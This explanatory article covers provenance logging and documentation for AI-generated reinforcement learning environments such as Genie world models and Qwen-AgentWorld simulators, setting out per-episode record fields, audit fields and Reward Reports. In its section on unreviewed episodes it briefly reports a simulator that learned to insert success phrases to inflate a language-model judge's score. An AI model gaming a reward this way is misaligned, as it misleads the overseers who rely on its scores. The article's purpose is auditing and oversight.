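# Provenance Logging and Documentation of Generated Reinforcement Learning Environments

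## What generated training environments are and why their records matter

Provenance logging is the practice of recording where data came from and what people or programs did with it afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error in a setting called an environment, and its experiences there are the data. For decades people mostly built these environments by hand, such as board games, physics simulators, and video games with scoring rules. Software can now generate them in large numbers, sometimes for a single use. Somebody who later asks why a trained system behaves as it does may find that the environments it learned in no longer exist. A provenance log lets them recreate those environments, or at least establish what they were. Few published sources propose a complete logging scheme for generated environments, so developers have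 to piece one together from related practices, such as dataset documentation and record-keeping for software builds.

### How an agent learns

An agent is a program that acts in an environment. At each step it receives an observation, such as a video frame or the text that a command printed, and its policy chooses an action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training changes. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of observations, actions and rewards within it. The reward signal is the number that measures how well the agent did, together with the code or model that computes it. The definition includes the scoring code because a developer who edits it changes what the agent learns, even if the rest of the environment stays the same.

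Training alternates between playing and adjusting. The policy plays a batch of episodes, a learning algorithm shifts the weights so that actions which led to high reward become more likely, and the altered policy plays the next batch. Let θₖ stand for the weights after k updates and Bₖ for the batch of trajectories that the policy produced with those weights. Each update then has the form

θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, Bₖ),

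where U is the learning algorithm with all its settings. At intervals the developers save a copy of the weights, a checkpoint. Chance enters at many points, in the layout of a level or in the choice between two equally promising actions, and programmers control it with a seed: a starting number from which a computer derives a whole sequence of random-looking draws, the same sequence each time.

Since Bₖ depends on θₖ, the agent's behaviour affects what data it sees. Unlike a fixed dataset, the training data do not exist before the run, and afterwards they are available only if somebody saved them or can reproduce them. Reproducing them is often practical for a hand-built environment, because the code is in a repository and the seed and saved actions supply much of what else is needed. For a generated environment, whether this is practical depends on what generated it.

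### Environments made of code, video and text

Some generators produce environments as programs. POET, a search algorithm, evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, and OMNI-EPIC has a language model write new tasks as code. A record-keeper can treat these environments much like hand-built ones, because each has a file that a person can open, read and rerun. The reward can be a line of code that checks whether a door is open.

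A world model leaves no such file. It is a neural network that predicts what happens next in an environment given the agent's actions. The best-known video example is Google DeepMind's Genie series. Genie 1 produced two-dimensional worlds. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) presented a model that turns a single image into a 3D world which a person or an agent can explore with keyboard and mouse. An encoder compresses each video frame into a small grid of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, predicts the next grid from the earlier ones and the current action. A decoder expands the prediction into a picture, and the cycle repeats. Genie 2 could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, though most of the published examples ran for 10 to 20 seconds.

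Genie 3 followed in August 2025. According to *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), the model generates a world from a typed description. The user can move through this world in real time, at 720p and 24 frames a second, and it stays consistent for a few minutes. The model makes each frame from the description, the user's actions and the earlier frames, with a visual memory that reaches back about a minute. Parker-Holder and Fruchter contrast this with NeRFs and Gaussian splatting, which also produce scenes a user can walk through but start from an explicit three-dimensional representation. A Genie 3 world has no map or list of objects to save, and if a tree goes out of view, the model will probably draw it again when the user looks back, but it may not. Users can also type "promptable world events" while the world is running, to change the weather or add a character, so the opening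 description determines only part of what an agent encounters.

The "few minutes" claimed for Genie 3 may be too high. At a games-industry conference in 2026, Google put the figure at around a minute, according to TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*. The public prototype, Project Genie, limited sessions to 60 seconds when it opened in January, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers*. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the successor on 27 October 2026, with built-in audio and steering by Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. A scene now stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice the predecessor's limit, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, which fits the one-minute figure for Genie 3 better than the original claim. DeepMind has given no resolution,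 frame rate or maximum session length, according to news.at's *Genie 4*, and it concedes that objects can still drift in longer sessions or after several typed edits.

The most important change in Genie 4 for documentation is probably that the work can be divided among several models. A Gemini model can plan steps and check frames while Genie draws them, and another model, Gemini Omni, grounds the result in real-world appearance. What an agent sees then depends on all of these models, each with its own version.

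A world model of this kind does not supply a reward. Parker-Holder and Fruchter state that Genie 3 is "not aware of the agent's goal" and only simulates what follows from the agent's actions. In one Genie 2 demonstration, DeepMind's agent SIMA, which follows written instructions in 3D games, faced a cabin with a red door and a cabin with a blue door, and the researchers told it to open the blue one. The world model generated the doors and the results of the agent's key presses, but it has no variable called "blue door open" that code could look up. Someone has to judge the frames, either a person or, at any large scale, a second model that scores them. That scoring model is also part of the training environment, and it can be wrong.

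In a third kind of generated environment a language model plays the part of a computer terminal, a search engine or a phone. The agent issues a command and the model writes what the real system would have printed, although no command runs. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained two such models on more than ten million recorded interactions with real systems. They imitate seven settings: web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers, desktop operating systems and tool calls over MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to software). For the graphical settings the model works with a textual description of the screen. Each prediction has the form

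ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ),

where f is the language model, the o's and a's are the observations and actions so far, ôₜ₊₁ is the predicted next observation, and c is the text that sets up the simulation. That text can have five parts: a task description, the list of allowed actions, the initial state of the machine, some example exchanges and a simulation instruction. The simulation instruction gives a developer a lever that real systems lack. In one of the team's examples, the simulated machine has 2 GB of free disk space, and the instruction requires a large software package to download normally and then fail while unpacking.

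### From testing agents to training them

An agent's weights stay fixed while it is tested in a generated world, but they change during training, so a training world becomes one of the causes of how the agent later behaves.

Published accounts of video worlds mostly describe tests and intentions. SIMA was evaluated on unfamiliar scenes in Genie 2 worlds, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter ran it in Genie 3 worlds to see whether such worlds would suit "future agent training". Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) introduced a version of the agent built on Gemini. According to InfoQ (2025), this version copes with new photorealistic worlds from Genie 3 and can improve in new environments from experience it generates itself. InfoQ does not specify whether those environments included Genie worlds.

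*SIMA 2 playing different games*, a press article that appears to reproduce a TechCrunch report, describes how the agent improves. When the team puts the agent in a new environment, one Gemini model invents tasks, a separate reward model scores the agent's attempts, and the scored attempts become training data. A world model without goals needs this kind of setup, and no step in it requires a person.

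The October 2026 coverage of Genie 4 still describes agent training mostly as a future use. Google DeepMind lists training environments for robots and agents among the uses, and according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, worlds like these "could" train agents such as SIMA. In the one experiment that the reports describe, Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model, broke robot tasks into steps that Genie 4 then simulated. This is rehearsal, and the reports don't mention any weights changing. The Free Press Journal, citing Wikipedia, adds that the self-driving company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a driving simulator. Training agents in Genie's video worlds looks plausible, and Google advertises it, but there is little public evidence that an agent has acquired skills there.

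The evidence for text is much better, because the Qwen Team trained agents inside its simulator and published the scores. It started with a small pool of real sessions on OpenClaw, an open-source platform where agents handle chores such as scheduling, email and managing files. It extracted the starting state and the user's request from each session, then varied both to produce 4,000 simulated environments. For each task it also generated a rubric describing what the end state should look like, and used it to set the reward. After Qwen3.5-35B-A3B trained in these environments, in episodes of up to 50 turns, its score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval, a benchmark of such chores, and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench.

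When the team replaced the simulator with a general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-Plus, the same procedure gave 66.7 and 47.8, hardly any gain. These are a developer's figures about its own product, but if they hold, the choice of simulator changed what the agent learned. A log without the simulator's version would then be missing one cause of the result.

### What nobody looked at

When people build an environment by hand, somebody has read the code or played the level at least once, and that review covers every later episode. A generated environment may exist for only one episode, without anyone ever seeing it. The Qwen Team had people approve each of the twelve prompt templates for training the simulator, but the checks it describes for a later set of 1,000 fictional search worlds are automated.

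Suppose a training run has 1,000,000 episodes, each of which the agent sees as two minutes of video at 24 frames a second. The run would contain 2.88 billion frames, or about 33,000 hours of video. One reviewer watching eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need nearly seventeen years to see it all, so people could review only a sample.

Some undetected errors in generated environments will be odd. The Genie 2 outtakes from Parker-Holder and colleagues include a garden where a ghost appears although the player is doing nothing, and a character who does parkour instead of snowboarding. If the ghost episode occurred in training, a reward model would have to score it, and the score would feed into the next update. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* similarly warns that an agent that learns from inaccurate physics may become very good at solving problems that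 do not exist outside the simulation.

Reward models have their own weaknesses. The Qwen Team found that its simulator, when trained against a language-model judge, had begun adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its output because they raised the score. To interpret such a score later, a reader needs to know which judge gave it and what instructions the judge had.

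The clearest case for keeping records comes from the fictional search worlds. The team built each around an invented database of 300 to 500 rows, so that an agent could not answer from memory and had to search. The simulation instruction required the search snippets to "tease information without fully answering". The team also trained the same base model against a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, both agents cut their searches from about 5 to about 3.5 per trajectory. Their use of a second tool, which fetches the full text of a page, rose from 2.5 to 4.0 fetches in the fictional worlds and fell from 2.5 to 1.5 on the live engine. The agent trained in the fictional worlds also did better on WideSearch, a benchmark of information gathering, with 50.3% against 45.6%.

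Suppose an investigator receives only the finished agent and notices that it opens far more pages than its peers. The likely cause is a requirement in a prompt that was given to the simulator but never to the agent. The investigator could find this explanation in minutes if the prompt was on file, but otherwise might guess the cause and could hardly confirm it.

A provenance record is the stored entry that shows where an episode came from and what the developers did with it, including the reward it earned, whether a filter discarded it and which update used it. Its core is the recipe, which consists of the inputs that produced the episode. These are the prompt, the seed, the world-model version, the sampler settings (which govern how the model makes its random choices), the policy version and the agent's actions. An audit is a later examination in which someone inside or outside the company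 reconstructs what happened in training and checks the developer's claims against these records.

If a generated episode takes place in a flooded warehouse where the lights fail halfway through, the prompt part of its input record has to include the opening description, the text of the lighting event and the frame at which that text arrived. An environment program can usually reproduce the episode from its recorded inputs, but a learned world model may not, because the same inputs can produce different frames on another run. In that case, the only faithful copy of what the agent saw is the video, if someone saved it.

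## What to record for each training episode

How much a developer should write down depends on what someone may later want to do with the record. The four levels of reconstruction, from least to most demanding, are reading a description of the episode, viewing what the agent saw, regenerating the episode, and recomputing the training update.

A description of an episode needs an identifier, the prompt that set up the world, the agent's task, the reason the episode ended, the outcome and the reward. These fields take up a few hundred bytes of text and let a reader count, for example, how many episodes took place in the dark.

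Viewing an episode requires a record of its observations. In a video world, these are the frames, aligned with the actions so that a viewer can see which key press came before each frame. Ordinary video compression does little harm for this purpose.

Regeneration means producing the episode again from its recipe instead of reading it from storage. It requires the whole recipe, plus the software and hardware that ran it. A conventional simulator can regenerate an episode exactly. Each recording in *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for simulated humanoid robots, includes a snapshot of the simulator's positions, velocities and controller state. Twenty replays of one recording from its snapshot were identical at every step. By contrast, D4RL, the most widely used benchmark for learning from stored trajectories, did not store its generation settings with the data, and nobody maintains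 the simulator versions it used any more. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), a software library for such datasets, rebuilt D4RL's tasks on current software, but the new data do not match the old exactly.

Recomputation means repeating a training update from stored inputs to check that it gives the recorded result. In θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, Bₖ), the checker needs the weights before the update, all the settings of U, and every trajectory in the batch in the form in which the learning algorithm read it. Many algorithms also use the ratio

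rₜ = π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ),

where aₜ is an action and hₜ is everything the policy had to go on at that point. The denominator is the probability that the policy gave the action while it was playing, and the numerator is the probability under the weights in training. The denominator has to come from the log. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), a system for training language models that plan for robots, a recording program sits next to the model server. It saves the context of each request, the generated tokens (the units of text a language model works with) and their log-probabilities, because a transcript assembled afterwards may differ from what the model received.

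In a video world, the policy takes frames as input, so recomputing its weights requires either the stored frames or a regeneration that matches them exactly. Compressed video may not be good enough. Minari, for example, can save frames as JPEGs, which lose some detail. If the agent learned from the original frames, recomputing from the JPEGs will produce slightly different weights.

### The fields

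The record should include the full prompt that the world model received, after the software filled in any template. It should also include the text and frame number of each task given to the agent, as it does for mid-run events, because the task can change during an episode. In Google DeepMind's training setup for SIMA 2, for example, a Gemini model adjusts the task while the agent plays. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook on training language models by reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) suggests logging a hash of the prompt (a short value computed from the text, which changes when the text does) to avoid storing the same prompt repeatedly. This works when a thousand episodes share a prompt, but each generated world may have its own, in which case the record needs the full text.

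The world model and the policy both draw random numbers, and often the judge and the program that invents tasks do too, so the seed for each needs its own entry. Minari's recording tool sensibly draws a seed and stores it with the episode if the user supplies none.

The record should identify the world model by a hash of its weights file, since the provider can change the weights behind a product name. A developer who rents the model over the internet cannot compute that hash and can only record the provider's version string and the time of the request. The record should also identify any helper models, like those in Genie 4.

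The record for each episode should include the sampler settings actually used, which may differ from those in the configuration file. Verma reports that vLLM, a widely used model server, can set the temperature to zero without warning when it draws a single sample. At zero temperature, the model always picks the most likely option, so the agent stops exploring.

The software and hardware entry covers package versions, the type of graphics processor and the numerical precision. Younis and colleagues point out that the same policy can produce different trajectories under different versions of a physics simulator. Precision can also change the policy itself. Verma ran policies in compressed formats that save memory. In one format, about 40% of the tokens differed from the uncompressed model's at the same seed and temperature. In another, 18.6% of the ratios rₜ fell outside the range from 0.8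 to 1.2, where the training software clips them. The policy that played therefore differed slightly from the one in the checkpoint, and a reader can only discover this if the developer logged the format.

The action log needs to include the frame at which each action took effect. If software translates the policy's output before the environment receives it, the log should include both versions. BiGym 2.0's recordings contain both the scaled numbers that the policy works with and the physical values.

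To identify the policy, the record needs the number of the last update and a hash of the weights the server loaded. A file path is not enough because the server can load an outdated copy, which Verma lists as a trap that leads the developer to train the wrong checkpoint. Most policies used in a run are also never saved to a file. If the developers save weights every 50 updates, a checker who wants the policy after update 417 has to recompute 17 updates from the weights saved at update 400, which requires full records of all 17 batches.

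The record should describe the reward code or reward model as carefully as the world model. Google DeepMind's technical report on SIMA 2 describes what the company calls a first preliminary example of an agent learning inside Genie 3. After the agent practised navigation in urban worlds, its scores rose on nearly all of those tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural landscapes that it had not trained in. A Gemini reward model rated each video from 0 to 100 using a rubric in its prompt, with 50 or more counting as success. The developers had tuned that prompt to agree with human preferences on a small set of trajectories. The reported gains appear to depend on the same reward model's ratings, so the record should include its version, prompt, sampler settings and the frames it received.

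Raw and final reward are separate entries because developers usually transform the raw reward into the final one. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) train teams of up to nine agents that share one policy. Individual tool calls earn rewards, but every agent learns from a single collective reward. Verma recommends logging each component of a reward that has several. In one of Verma's runs, a search agent's accuracy fell while it improved on side terms such as cost, and the total reward looked fine throughout. The fields also need correct definitions. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a robot memory benchmark, includes a warning that the inherited description of the reward field in its files mentions a 1 on the final step, whereas the stored rewards vary from step to step.

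The termination reason should be recorded separately from success, as in *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), where an interaction can end through completion, cancellation, a valid refusal, an unrecoverable failure or an exhausted turn budget. The most important distinction is between an episode that really ended and one that a time limit cut off, because many algorithms estimate the reward still to come after the last step. If the episode really ended, no reward remains and the learning target is y = r, the last reward. If the time limit cut it off, the target is y = r + γV, where V is the estimated future reward and γ is a discount slightly below 1. With r = 0, γ = 0.99 and V = 0.6, the targets are 0 and 0.594. In a run of two-minute video episodes, nearly all may end at the time limit, so recording them as real endings would distort the final target in almost every episode. The time limit should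 also be recorded because it can change during training, as it does in the work of Zarov and colleagues, who raise theirs over time.

The record of a filter decision should include the result of each check and the threshold in force. For JoyInside-VLM-Agent, a trajectory enters the supervised training set only if it passes every hard check and its quality score reaches a threshold. The last field records whether the episode was used in an update and, if so, which one, with what weight and how many times, since some algorithms reuse old experience. This field also links the episode to later checkpoints.

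### Ten audit fields, tested on a video world

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026), a survey of more than 150 studies and system reports, proposes ten audit fields for agent trajectories. Its examples are software repositories, browsers and databases. The right-hand column applies each field to a video world model, which the paper's list does not cover.

| Audit field | What Li and colleagues want released | In a video world model |
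|---|---|---|
| Task state | initial state, files, repository snapshot, environment version | no file to save; prompt, starting image and weights identifier stand in for it |
| Goal and constraints | user goal, hidden tests, forbidden actions | carries over, with a frame number for each change of task |
| Action schema | tool formats, permissions, timeouts | list of keys and mouse ranges, once per run |
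| Observations | tool outputs, logs, screenshots, errors | the video, by far the largest item |
| State diffs | file changes, patches, database changes | no variables to compare; only differences between frames |
| Failures and retries | invalid actions, failed calls, recovery attempts | no error messages; failure is visible only in the frames |
| Terminal predicate | tests, grader or judge that defines success | reward model with its rubric and threshold, plus the time limit |
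| Scaffold metadata | planner, memory, prompt template, stopping rule | carries over, and includes any model that invents tasks or events |
| Budget and sampling | attempts, token budget, time limit, temperature | two sets of sampler settings, for policy and world model |
| Lineage and split | generator, teacher, verifier version, filters, data split | carries over, with the world model among the generators |

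Task state is the most serious problem. A software task has a folder that a developer can copy, and a simulator has a list of positions, but a running world model's state is its memory of recent frames and actions. For Genie 3, a minute of visual memory is roughly 1,440 frames. Someone with access to the model's internals could save that memory in compressed form and perhaps restart the world from it, though this is an inference from the published descriptions of Genie. A customer who rents the model probably couldn't do it.

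State diffs fail for the same reason, since closing a valve in the flooded warehouse changes no variable. A second model can describe what changed from the video, but its description is an estimate, and the log has to label it with that model's version.

The list also omits seeds and an episode's weight in an update, probably because Li and colleagues were thinking of published datasets rather than a run's internal log.

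### Failed and discarded episodes

Most attempts at a hard task fail. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) compares seven policies on twelve tasks with real robots, and 2,288 (73%) of the 3,118 policy runs released with it failed. Each run has an outcome label and the identifier of the checkpoint that produced it.

The log has to include failed attempts because they also change the weights. Algorithms commonly compare each attempt's reward with the average for its group and learn from the difference, called the advantage. Suppose four attempts at one task earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.4, so the second attempt has an advantage of +0.1 and the update makes its actions more likely. If the developer then deletes the two failures from the log, the average rises to 0.7 and the second attempt appears to have an advantage of −0.2. An auditor working from the edited log would conclude that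 training discouraged the behaviour when it had encouraged it.

Li and colleagues instead object that cleaned transcripts lose failed actions, retries and recoveries, where a reader can see which action made the difference.

Episodes that a filter rejected before training didn't affect the weights directly, but they help explain the result. If a quality check rejected most of the dark scenes because the frames looked faulty, the agent got little practice in the dark, and the accepted episodes alone won't show why. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which builds training data for tool-using agents, keeps each accepted sample linked to the decision that admitted it. Rejected episodes need a similar link to the decision that excluded them.

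The log should keep at least an identifier, the recipe and the error for each crashed episode. *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open language model, comes with unusually complete counts for its terminal sessions. The developers kept 11,653 of 11,944 raw runs from one source. Of the runs they kept, 8,488 passed the automatic tests and 3,165 did not. Readers can tell that 291 runs are missing, though not what happened in them. Whole training runs also fail, and *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for managing robot data, keeps records of them with warning codes and failure categories.

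### A filled-in record

The run of 1,000,000 two-minute episodes and the values below are invented. The run has 1,000 episodes per update, so episode 417,203 was played with the weights from update 417 and used in update 418. The right-hand column gives the lowest level of reconstruction that needs each field.

| Field | Value | Needed from |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | run A, episode 417,203 | description |
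| Prompt | "A flooded warehouse at night, lit by ceiling lamps, first-person view" | description |
| Event | frame 1,440: "All the lights fail" | description |
| Task | "Find the red valve and close it" | description |
| Termination | time limit, frame 2,880 | description |
| Raw reward | 46 of 100 (failure; threshold 50) | description |
| Final reward | 0.46 | description |
| Video | file name and hash | viewing |
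| Actions | 2,880 entries of 8 bytes (keys, buttons, mouse movement) | viewing |
| Seeds | world model 90211, policy 5518, judge 77 | regeneration |
| World model | wm-3.2, hash of weights | regeneration |
| World sampler | temperature 1.0, 4 refinement steps per frame | regeneration |
| Software and hardware | package list, processor type, driver, 16-bit precision | regeneration |
| Policy | after update 417, hash of weights | regeneration |
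| Reward model | judge-2, hash of weights, prompt, temperature 0, 2 frames a second | recomputation |
| Filters | blank-frame check passed; consistency 0.81 (threshold 0.70) | recomputation |
| Action log-probabilities | 2,880 values of 4 bytes | recomputation |
| Use in training | update 418, once, weight 1.0, batch average 0.51, advantage −0.05 | recomputation |

The text fields, including full-length hashes, take up about 3 kilobytes if the judge's prompt and the package list are stored in a file shared by the whole run. The actions add 2,880 × 8 = 23,040 bytes and the log-probabilities add 2,880 × 4 = 11,520 bytes, for a total of about 38 kilobytes without the video. If the agent also writes out its reasoning, as SIMA 2 does, every thousand tokens adds about 8 kilobytes for the tokens and their log-probabilities.

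Verma accepts logging only a sample of training episodes when the volume gets too high. The episode logs take 38 kilobytes each, or about 38 gigabytes for the run, so there is little reason to sample anything except the video.

### Two gaps that surface late

The first gap is a reward model without a version. Suppose the judge in the example is a hosted model, the log has only its product name, and the provider replaces it around update 600 with one that scores six points higher on average. An episode like the one above would now get 52 instead of 46 and count as a success. Nothing would break, but somebody plotting the success rate months later would see a jump and be unable to tell whether the agent improved, the worlds got easier or the judge became more lenient. Rescoring the old videos with the new judge would make the curve comparable, but it would not recover the rewards the agent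 learned from, because the provider no longer offers the old judge. Li and colleagues describe correctness as "a versioned verifier contract" for this kind of reason, and ask developers to report the version, the filtering rule and the known failure modes. Verma's log has separate version fields for the reward code and the parser, which extracts the answer from the agent's output.

An overwritten prompt template is harder to notice. Suppose the developer saves space by storing only the template's name and the words that fill its blanks, such as "warehouse", "flooded" and "night". In the third week, a colleague adds "with clearly marked exits" to the template and saves it under the same name. Every earlier record now points to a prompt that its world model never received. Somebody may discover the mistake by regenerating an early episode and seeing exit signs that are missing from the stored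 video. Without a video, an auditor who asks why the agent depends on exit signs will read the template and wrongly conclude that every warehouse had them.

Verma describes a related failure in language models, where the template that wraps the prompt differs between training and evaluation. The training reward rises while the evaluation score falls, and evaluation shows formatting errors that training did not. Verma's remedy is to store a hash of the filled-in template with the run's settings. In the warehouse case, a hash would reveal the edit but not the old wording, so the record needs the text as well.

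## Reward reports, datasheets and model cards for a changing set of environments

Even a complete record of the warehouse episode does not show why the lights failed. It contains the text of the event and the frame number, but a reader cannot tell whether the developers wanted the agent to practise in the dark or whether the model that generates events introduced the failure without their direction. The record also gives a success threshold of 50 without a reason. The developers may know that the judge sometimes passes an agent that only stands next to the valve. Unless somebody writes down such knowledge, the assumptions behind the run and the name of the person who could have stopped it, an auditor two years later has to rediscover them.

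The best-known standard documents for this kind of information are datasheets, which describe datasets, and model cards, which describe trained models. Reward Reports are less common, but they are the closest fit for a run with generated environments because they describe systems that keep learning.

### Datasheets and model cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes documenting datasets with datasheets like those that describe the operating characteristics and test results of electronic components. Its questions fall into seven groups that roughly follow a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Creators state why they made the dataset, who paid for it, what each item represents, how many items there are, and whether these are a sample of a larger set. They also list known errors, when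 the data were collected, who collected them and for what pay, and whether the raw data still exist. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and want creators to read them all before collecting data.

A model card is a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) divides it into nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The intended use section also lists unsuitable uses, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys.

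Mitchell and colleagues mainly ask developers to report results separately for different groups and conditions, and for combinations of them. This is useful for agents too. If an agent succeeds in 55% of bright worlds and 5% of dark ones, and a fifth of the worlds are dark, its overall rate is 45%, which hides how rarely it succeeds in dark ones. The section on training data is less useful here, because Mitchell and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to describe the data in detail. They ask at least for the distribution of the data over the relevant factors, which in the invented run would include the share of dark worlds.

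### What a fixed dataset takes for granted

A datasheet works best when the dataset is complete before training starts. In the run of 1,000,000 episodes, each batch instead depends on the current policy. The agent may rarely leave the first room after 100 updates but cross the whole building after 900, so the same prompts lead to very different video. A datasheet written at update 100 would be accurate about the first 100,000 episodes but misleading about most of the others.

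Some datasheet questions lose their meaning for a world model. Nobody can check whether a sample of episodes represents the "larger set" it came from, because that set is everything the model could draw for any prompt and any sequence of key presses. Other questions carry over very well. Gebru and colleagues ask whether a dataset relies on external resources and whether anyone guarantees that these will stay the same. A rented world model or a rented judge is such a resource, and in most cases there is probably no such guarantee.

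The standard definition of an environment assumes that it stays fixed. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning environments, defines an environment as the "immutable laws" of the agent's world, consisting of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function P(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. In a learned video world, P consists of the world model's weights and sampler settings. Replacing the weights therefore creates a new environment, even if the name and prompts stay the same. The survey treats the task separately, as a goal that the reward adds to the environment, so a new judge changes the task but not the environment. Useful documentation needs to distinguish these two changes.

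Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets are not meant for provenance or version tracking, although a new version of a dataset should come with an updated datasheet. Environments can change too often for most teams to update a datasheet each time. During the training of Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

### Reward Reports

Reward reports first appeared in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper that proposed them as a third document to complement datasheets and model cards. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) developed the idea into a full template, which they revised in March 2023. They give three reasons why a series of model cards would not be enough. First, a system's effects change after its release, and each update can undo earlier work on reducing harm. Second,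 model cards do not explain why the designers chose a learning algorithm or what evidence would change their minds. Third, a model can change while its interface looks the same to users.

The template has six sections. Gilbert and colleagues do not discuss generated environments, so the right-hand column below adapts the template to the invented run.

| Section | What Gilbert and colleagues ask for | Possible content for the run of generated worlds |
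|---|---|---|
| System details | owner, dates, contact, related papers | team, start date, one named person who can stop the run |
| Optimization intent | goal and reason for using learning; metrics in the reward; oversight metrics outside it; known failure modes | find and operate objects in unfamiliar buildings; judge's score; share of dark worlds; judge passes agents that stand beside the valve |
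| Institutional interface | agencies whose role the system takes over; other stakeholders; explanations; ways to contest decisions | world-model supplier; team that will deploy the agent; how a reviewer can object to a reward rule |
| Implementation | reward, environment, measurement, algorithm, data flow, limitations, engineering tricks | rubric and threshold with reasons; planned mix of prompts; filters; treatment of a crashed judge |
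| Evaluation | test environment, results, validity of the results, required standards | success in worlds from other sources; success by lighting |
| System maintenance | reporting cadence, update triggers, changelog | review every 100 updates; numeric triggers; dated entries |

The template is based on three types of feedback. In control feedback, the system's actions depend on its observations. In the warehouse, the policy maps a frame to a key press while its weights stay the same. In behaviour feedback, the collected data changes the policy through the update θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, Bₖ). In exogenous feedback, the world outside the system changes in response to it. Gilbert and colleagues mention Los Gatos, California, where routing apps recommended shortcuts to so many drivers that the side streets filled up.

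Unlike an ordinary training simulator, an environment generator can react to the agent's progress over weeks. If a model invents harder tasks when the agent scores well, or if developers train their next world model on the agent's videos, something like exogenous feedback begins before anyone deploys the agent. The reward report's implementation section should describe any such loop.

The maintenance section of a Reward Report sets the reporting cadence, which is the planned interval between reviews, and the update triggers, which are events that require an earlier revision. A trigger might be a metric that crosses a safety threshold or a request from a group with the right to demand an audit. The section also contains a changelog, which lists each update with its date, the reason for it and what the team learned. Gilbert and colleagues call the changelog the "key difference" between Reward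 Reports and other documentation. In Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, Lambert writes that the changelog should also include changes that users notice, such as harmful or unexpected responses.

### What the published examples contain

Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of BlenderBot 3 on a report about the chatbot, which Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve through user feedback. Users could vote on each message with a thumb up or down, but they gave a positive reaction only about 4% of the time and flagged about 1% of messages as off-topic. The report warns that this reward signal may therefore capture only the best and worst messages, a warning that a log of votes would not contain.

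Other parts of the report are thin. The fields for measurement details and engineering tricks are blank. Meta had not announced how often it would retrain the model or what would trigger a revision, so the report's suggestion that a public scandal might trigger one is a guess. The changelog had no updates to include by January 2023, and most of it describes a separate Meta project.

The report on MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, also covers its predecessors AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It describes a failure in a 2016 Go match, when AlphaGo's search had discarded a move by Lee Sedol as irrelevant and AlphaGo then played badly for several moves. But the engineering tricks are "Not documented", the limitations are blank, and the changelog is "N/A". The evaluation section notes that for games the simulator is reality, so the tests match the training, which a developer of generated worlds can't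 claim.

The changelog for MovieLens, a film recommendation website, has 13 entries from 1997 to 2015, which Gilbert and colleagues reconstructed from a published history. The site ranks films by

0.9 · rank(predicted rating) + 0.1 · rank(popularity).

According to another part of the report, popularity was added to the reward formula only in version 4.0. The changelog entry for that version lists the new interface, a choice of recommendation models and a source for film posters, but not this change.

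Project Flow is a testbed for controlling traffic with reinforcement learning. Gilbert and colleagues wrote a reward report for a hypothetical deployment of it on a Californian motorway exit. In the fourth of six changelog entries, officials notice that the controller slows diesel vehicles near the exit, and they add a metric to monitor this. Ten weeks later, residents complain about diesel traffic in their streets, and the officials find the probable cause in the changelog. The example illustrates well what a changelog is for, although the report's section on failure modes dates the first mention of the diesel problem to the third entry, not the fourth.

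### Newer templates

There seems to be no public evidence that any major developer adopted Reward Reports after 2023. Gilbert and colleagues had started a public collection that outsiders could contribute to. In January 2026, the Reward Reports project page still advertised for interns and included a biography that described the summer of 2021 as upcoming. The outdated page is only indirect evidence that developers did not adopt the template, because companies may use it internally.

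*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes that researchers who evaluate an agent publish the full record of its runs, along with the rules used to turn that record into a score. Each rule would come with a "drops manifest" listing what it left out. The paper's audit of 50 popular repositories for training and testing agents found none that reports the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the headline score.

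The rule for handling a crashed reward function also affects training. Masters and colleagues found that the Verifiers training library records a reward of zero after a crash, while TRL marks the reward as missing. Suppose three attempts earn 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the judge crashes on a fourth. If the crash counts as zero, the average is 0.375 and the second attempt has an advantage of +0.125, so training reinforces it. If the average skips the missing value, it is 0.5 and the second attempt's advantage is 0. A developer should state the rule in the implementation section, because a zero from a crash looks like an ordinary failure in the log.

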